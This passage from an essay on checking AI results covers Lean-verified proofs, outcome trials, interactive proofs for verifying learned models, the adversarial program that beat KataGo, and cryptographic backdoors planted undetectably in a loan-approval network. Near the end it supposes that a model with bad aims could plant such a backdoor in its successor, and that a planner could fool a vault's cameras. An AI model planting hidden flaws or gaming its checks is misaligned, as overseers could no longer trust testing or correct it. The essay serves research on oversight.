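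The selection may also have removed the judgements that matter most here. If one researcher has a correct hunch but can't explain it to the others, the group is likely to keep disagreeing, and the pair is likely to drop out. The remaining pairs would favour knowledge that people can put into words, which makes the models' low scores more surprising. A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to reach a considered opinion. If so, the benchmark mostly compares first impressions, as the matches between Stockfish's two evaluations did, and both people and models might do better with a month to study each pair.

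## Checking results without understanding how they were found

Research proposals seldom come with a record of success, but a theorem comes with a proof, which people can check without knowing how anyone thought of it. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP. This statement is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics now that the Riemann hypothesis has a proof.

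VP ≠ VNP concerns two formulas that look almost identical, the determinant and the permanent. For a square of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In a larger square, both formulas add up one product for every way of choosing one number from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. A 20-by-20 square has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products, but the minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant with only about 2,700 multiplications. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

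Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n-by-n matrix with additions and multiplications takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps, for some constant c. This grows faster than any polynomial, because a polynomial such as n³ equals 2^(3 log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log n.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Anthropic's 70-page paper on VP≠VNP, the algebraic version of P≠NP, came with 73,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). OpenAI's proof appeared less than four hours later, used a different approach and came with 440,000 lines of Lean. Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks the advance goes far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques, 张 reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026).

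Every step of a Lean proof must follow by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier steps, and a program called the kernel checks each one. Once the steps are written down, the check is the same whether they came from a lucky guess or a brilliant idea. The proof also qualifies as deliberation, because people could follow every step. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines. A clerk who checked one line every ten seconds would need about 24 working years, but a tree of copies of the clerk could share the work.

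People may never understand the intuition that led the model to those steps, but they don't have to rely on it. Wei Dai worried about a process that outputs true statements only when people can check them. Such a process would be harmless here because the kernel checks all its output.

People still have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean statement that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. The statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. No proof of it will pass. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof will pass and somebody has to notice that it proves too little.

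In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code might assume so. Checking the statement can also take a lot of work. One recent Lean project needed about 5,600 lines of definitions to state the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups.

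Comparator, a tool for Lean, checks whether a solution proves the theorems a reader has named, using only axioms the reader permits. It can also run a second kernel in case the first has a bug. But no such tool can decide which theorems the reader should name. Someone who wanted a proof that one transit plan is better than another would first have to define "better" in Lean, and the proof would show only that the plan is better by that definition.

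### Certainty before understanding

Many mathematicians regard understanding, rather than a verified answer, as the goal of their work. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration, reproduced in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they consider solving problems a proxy for understanding. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas, and other mathematicians then simplified those ideas until students could learn them. The medallists fear that companies will damage this process by producing true-or-false verdicts ever faster.

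The results OpenAI released in October included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. This is the conjecture that, given a system of simple equations of which 99% can hold at once, finding values that satisfy even 1% is at least as hard as every problem in NP. The proof had a Lean certificate before anyone understood it. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found the paper barely readable on the first night and called its central construction "alien craziness". Aaronson (2026) reports in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* that she was lecturing on the proof about three weeks later. By then she had studied it with other experts and an OpenAI model, and could offer a mental map of it and point out ingredients that might be useful elsewhere.

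Within weeks, Moshkovitz understood a proof she had failed to find in about 17 years. This supports the hope that explaining a discovery can be much easier than making it. But a proof is the most favourable case, because it already consists of explicit steps, unlike a network's weights.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied to the medallists that mathematicians' idea of understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, exceeded what any one mathematician could fully absorb. In a dialogue on the Computational Complexity blog, loosely based on a real dinner conversation, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow says he can't get excited about reading the new proofs, because Lean has verified most of them and anyone who wants a related theorem can ask a model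 to adapt the old proof. That is enough for someone who only wants to use theorems, but judging whether a definition captures what people care about still requires understanding the subject.

### Judging by results

Outside mathematics, people usually check a method by seeing whether it works. CASP's assessors compare predicted protein structures with ones determined by experiment, and chess engine developers have two versions of an engine play each other thousands of times. Medical researchers run randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance so that the groups should otherwise be alike on average. If patients in such a trial do better when their doctors use a classifier's advice, the classifier helps, even if no one can explain how it works.

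Trials can also overturn good reasoning. In the 1980s doctors knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were a sign of danger, and they had drugs that suppressed them, so it seemed obvious that the drugs would save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients who received one of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo. More discussion probably would not have settled the question as well as counting the deaths did.

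### Testing a seller's claim

An outcome test shows how often a rule is wrong, but not whether a better one exists. Shafer (2026), in *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML*, imagines a seller who wants a million dollars for a model with 80% accuracy. The buyer can easily confirm the accuracy, because about 600 random cases are enough to estimate it to within five percentage points with 90% confidence, whether the model has ten weights or ten billion. Judging whether 80% is good is much harder. It may be the best anyone can do if the outcomes are partly random, but otherwise a competitor might reach 99%.

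Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, made this a mathematical problem. Let L(h) be the error rate of a rule h, and let L(H) be the lowest error rate that rules in some class H can achieve. The buyer, or verifier, wants a rule with

L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε,

where ε is a small tolerance. The verifier has some data and exchanges messages with the seller, or prover, who has learned a rule. An honest prover should nearly always be able to convince the verifier. A dishonest one should almost never get a bad rule accepted, however much computing power it has. If the verifier knows that some rule in H makes no errors, testing h on a few fresh cases is enough. Otherwise the verifier also needs evidence about all the rules that nobody has shown them.

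Suppose there are 5,000 equally common kinds of patient, and a rule labels each kind "sick" or "healthy". The seller's model is right 80% of the time. The seller claims that no rule can do better, because within every kind 80% of patients fit the model's label and 20% don't, for reasons the data don't record. To find a better rule independently, the buyer would have to learn about most of the kinds, and it takes about 11,500 random patients just to come across 90% of them.

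The buyer can test the claim with 500 patients. They form 124,750 pairs, and in about 25 of these both patients are of the same kind. If the seller is right, two such patients have different diagnoses with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so about eight of the pairs should differ. Suppose instead that the seller is lying, and a patient's kind determines the diagnosis completely but the model is wrong about 1,000 kinds. Then no pair will differ. If the seller's claim were true, the chance of finding no differing pairs would be 0.68²⁵, or less than 1 in 10,000. The buyer can therefore reject the claim after seeing fewer than a tenth of the kinds, without knowing which labels are wrong.

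Subtler lies can also be detected. Suppose p is the share of patients of a given kind who fit the model's label, and p averages 0.8. The expected share of differing pairs is then 0.32 − 2Var(p), where Var(p) measures how much p varies between kinds. A better rule could exist only if p were below one half for some kinds, and that variation would lower the share of differing pairs below 0.32. Smaller reductions take more patients to detect.

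Shafer outlines a more general protocol with the same structure. The prover sends a table of how often each combination of input and label occurs. The verifier tests whether a random sample fits the table, using a sample size proportional to the square root of the table's size. If the sample fits, the verifier can calculate from the table how well the best rule would do. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that verifying a learned rule and testing data against a claimed distribution are, in general, closely related.

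The number of cases that verification saves depends on the class of rules. A class's VC dimension, d, is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. In the example, d is 5,000. Learning takes a number of cases roughly proportional to d. For some classes, verification needs only about √d cases, and Shafer and Saachi Mutreja proved in 2023 that it can never need far fewer. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for other classes, verification takes nearly as many cases as learning.

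Sometimes the verifier can also use data that is easier to collect. Suppose a lamp is connected to some of 100 switches and, apart from occasional errors, is lit when an even number of those switches are up. Someone who can set the switches can find the connected ones by flipping them one at a time. Nobody knows an efficient way to find them from random settings, but anyone who is told the answer can check it against a few dozen such settings. Goldwasser and colleagues extended this idea to a broad class of functions. In *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024) reduced the amount of data required, which for some tasks no longer depends on the number of switches.

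Two competing sellers can make the buyer's task easier still. If one is honest and they disagree about a case's label, the buyer can look up the true label to find out who is lying. In *Refereed Learning* (2025), this allows a verifier to pick a model nearly as good as the better of two opaque ones after looking up a single true label. Debate can similarly narrow a dispute to one small claim, but a judge then has to assess that claim instead of looking up the answer.

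These protocols need cases with known labels from the population where the rule will be used. With a sample from the wrong hospitals, rules that rely on shortcuts would pass, just as they pass ordinary held-out tests. The practical protocols also cover only classes of rules much simpler than large neural networks. And the protocols concern average error. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues point out in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* that this guarantees nothing about any particular answer.

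Amit and colleagues propose training models to prove to a checking algorithm that each answer is correct. For instance, a model might answer that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. It can prove this by showing that 53 divides both numbers and that 53 = 212 − 159, so any number that divides both must also divide 53. But this method requires an algorithm that can check the proof, and nobody has one for a diagnosis.

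### Beating a program that nobody can outplay

A program can perform very well on average and still fail badly in situations its tests rarely include. KataGo beats nearly everyone at Go. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that they trained a second program, the adversary, just to beat it. The adversary practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and used that copy's network to predict KataGo's replies. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could beat the adversary.

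In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. One guess is that its network evaluates a group by passing information from stone to stone, and that this fails when the stones form a loop.

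Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help during play. He could count the empty points next to the ring, which KataGo in effect failed to do, so explicit reasoning corrected a learned judgement that is normally far better than any person's. However, players had studied KataGo's games for years without noticing the weakness, and they learned of it only after a program trained to beat KataGo exposed it.

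Knowing about the flaw was not enough to remove it. KataGo's developers added positions with such rings to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence, training against a series of new adversaries, and a different network design. The defences stopped some of the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries still won roughly three-quarters to nine-tenths of their games, mostly with variations on the ring.

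Opponents who try to play good Go rarely create these positions, so ordinary matches didn't reveal the flaw. Such a rare flaw may not matter in a classifier of retinal photographs, because patients aren't trying to fool it, but it matters a great deal when another system is searching for inputs that the classifier will judge favourably, as the planner does in the story of the vault.

### Flaws that no test will find

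Wang and colleagues found KataGo's weakness by searching for it, but Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that some flaws could not be found by any feasible search. They imagine a bank that pays a company to train a network for approving loans. The company secretly adds a mechanism based on digital signatures, which computers use to confirm who sent a message. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of a secret key can produce one.

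The altered network reads the least significant digits of an application, such as the pennies in the applicant's income, as a message and a signature. If the signature is valid, the network reverses its decision. Otherwise it behaves normally. The company can get any application approved by changing these digits. If random digits form a valid signature with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, a tester who tried a billion applications a second for the age of the universe would have roughly a one in a trillion chance of triggering the mechanism.

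An inspector might find this mechanism in the weights. But for certain simple kinds of network, the same paper describes a flaw that the company can plant just by choosing the supposedly random numbers used in training. Nobody can feasibly tell the resulting network from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights and the training data. Both proofs assume that certain problems in cryptography are hard.

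The altered network would also pass the statistical check described above, because errors on inputs that never turn up in a sample don't affect the average. But a buyer may be able to avoid the effects of a flaw without finding it. In 2024 Goldwasser, Shafer and two colleagues showed how to do this for rules with a suitable mathematical structure. If the correct rule is linear, for example, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r. The buyer picks r at random, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first, so the digits hidden in x never reach the model. Nobody knows an equation like this for creditworthiness.

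Somebody has to plant such a flaw deliberately, and there is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce one. But in iterated amplification each model helps train the next, so a model with bad aims and enough skill could plant such a flaw in its successor. The overseer could not count on testing to reveal it.

### Decisions without a check

A wrong prediction of a protein's structure does little harm, and researchers can learn from it. Some mistakes, such as releasing a dangerous organism or giving a model control of the systems that could shut it down, leave no chance to try again. A city can partly undo a bad transit plan, but only after years of poor service, and its planners never find out how well the rejected plan would have worked.

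Measurements can also mislead. The heart drug trial enrolled patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had suppressed, so the treatment was working by that measure. Doctors discovered the mistake because the trial also counted deaths, which are hard to get wrong. The vault has no measure that reliable, and a second camera would help only until the planner found a trick that worked on both.

None of these checks is available for a decision if nobody can define success precisely enough to prove anything about it, no trustworthy outcome will arrive in time, and there are too few similar cases with known results to sample. This is largely true of choosing a transit plan, deciding which safety research to fund, and deciding whether to give a powerful model control that people could not take back. Christiano and Irving designed amplification and debate for decisions like these.

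People can often check parts of such a decision. Engineers can prove that a signalling system never sends two trains onto the same stretch of track, and planners can compare a model's passenger forecasts with figures from cities that have already built a line. An overseer can therefore split the question to settle as much of it as possible with proofs and records. Someone still has to weigh shorter journeys against the loss of a neighbourhood, and notice any important consequence of the plan that nobody thought to ask about.
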